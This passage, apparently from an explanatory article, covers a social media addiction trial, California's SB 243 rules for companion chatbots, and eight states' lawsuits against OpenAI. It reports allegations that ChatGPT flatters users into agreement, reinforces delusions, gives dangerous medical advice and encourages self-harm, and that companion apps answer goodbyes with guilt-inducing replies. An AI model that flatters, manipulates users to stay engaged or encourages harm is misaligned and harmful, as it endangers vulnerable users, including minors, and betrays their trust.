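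The second Los Angeles trial was due to test two teenagers' claims. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with them, which left Snap as the only defendant at the end of October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Settlements don't establish who is right, and a verdict about one woman is weak evidence of how feeds affect people in general.

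California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

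An early version of SB 243 would also have required operators to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement. The law therefore doesn't specifically prohibit the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages users to harm themselves or others. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states attribute this behaviour partly to a design that makes the chatbot agreeable and engaging so that users trust it. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general describes "a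 trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms the chatbot's safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading, age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figure that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when reminded. Without a comparison group that gets no reminders, this figure doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway.

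The states rely largely on consumer protection law, and argue that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. This may be easier to prove than manipulation, because a court can compare the company's claims with the product's behaviour without deciding whether the chatbot impaired anyone's reasoning. But a company could respond to a ruling about misleading claims by changing its marketing but not how it trains the chatbot. The states are therefore also asking the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, especially with young users.
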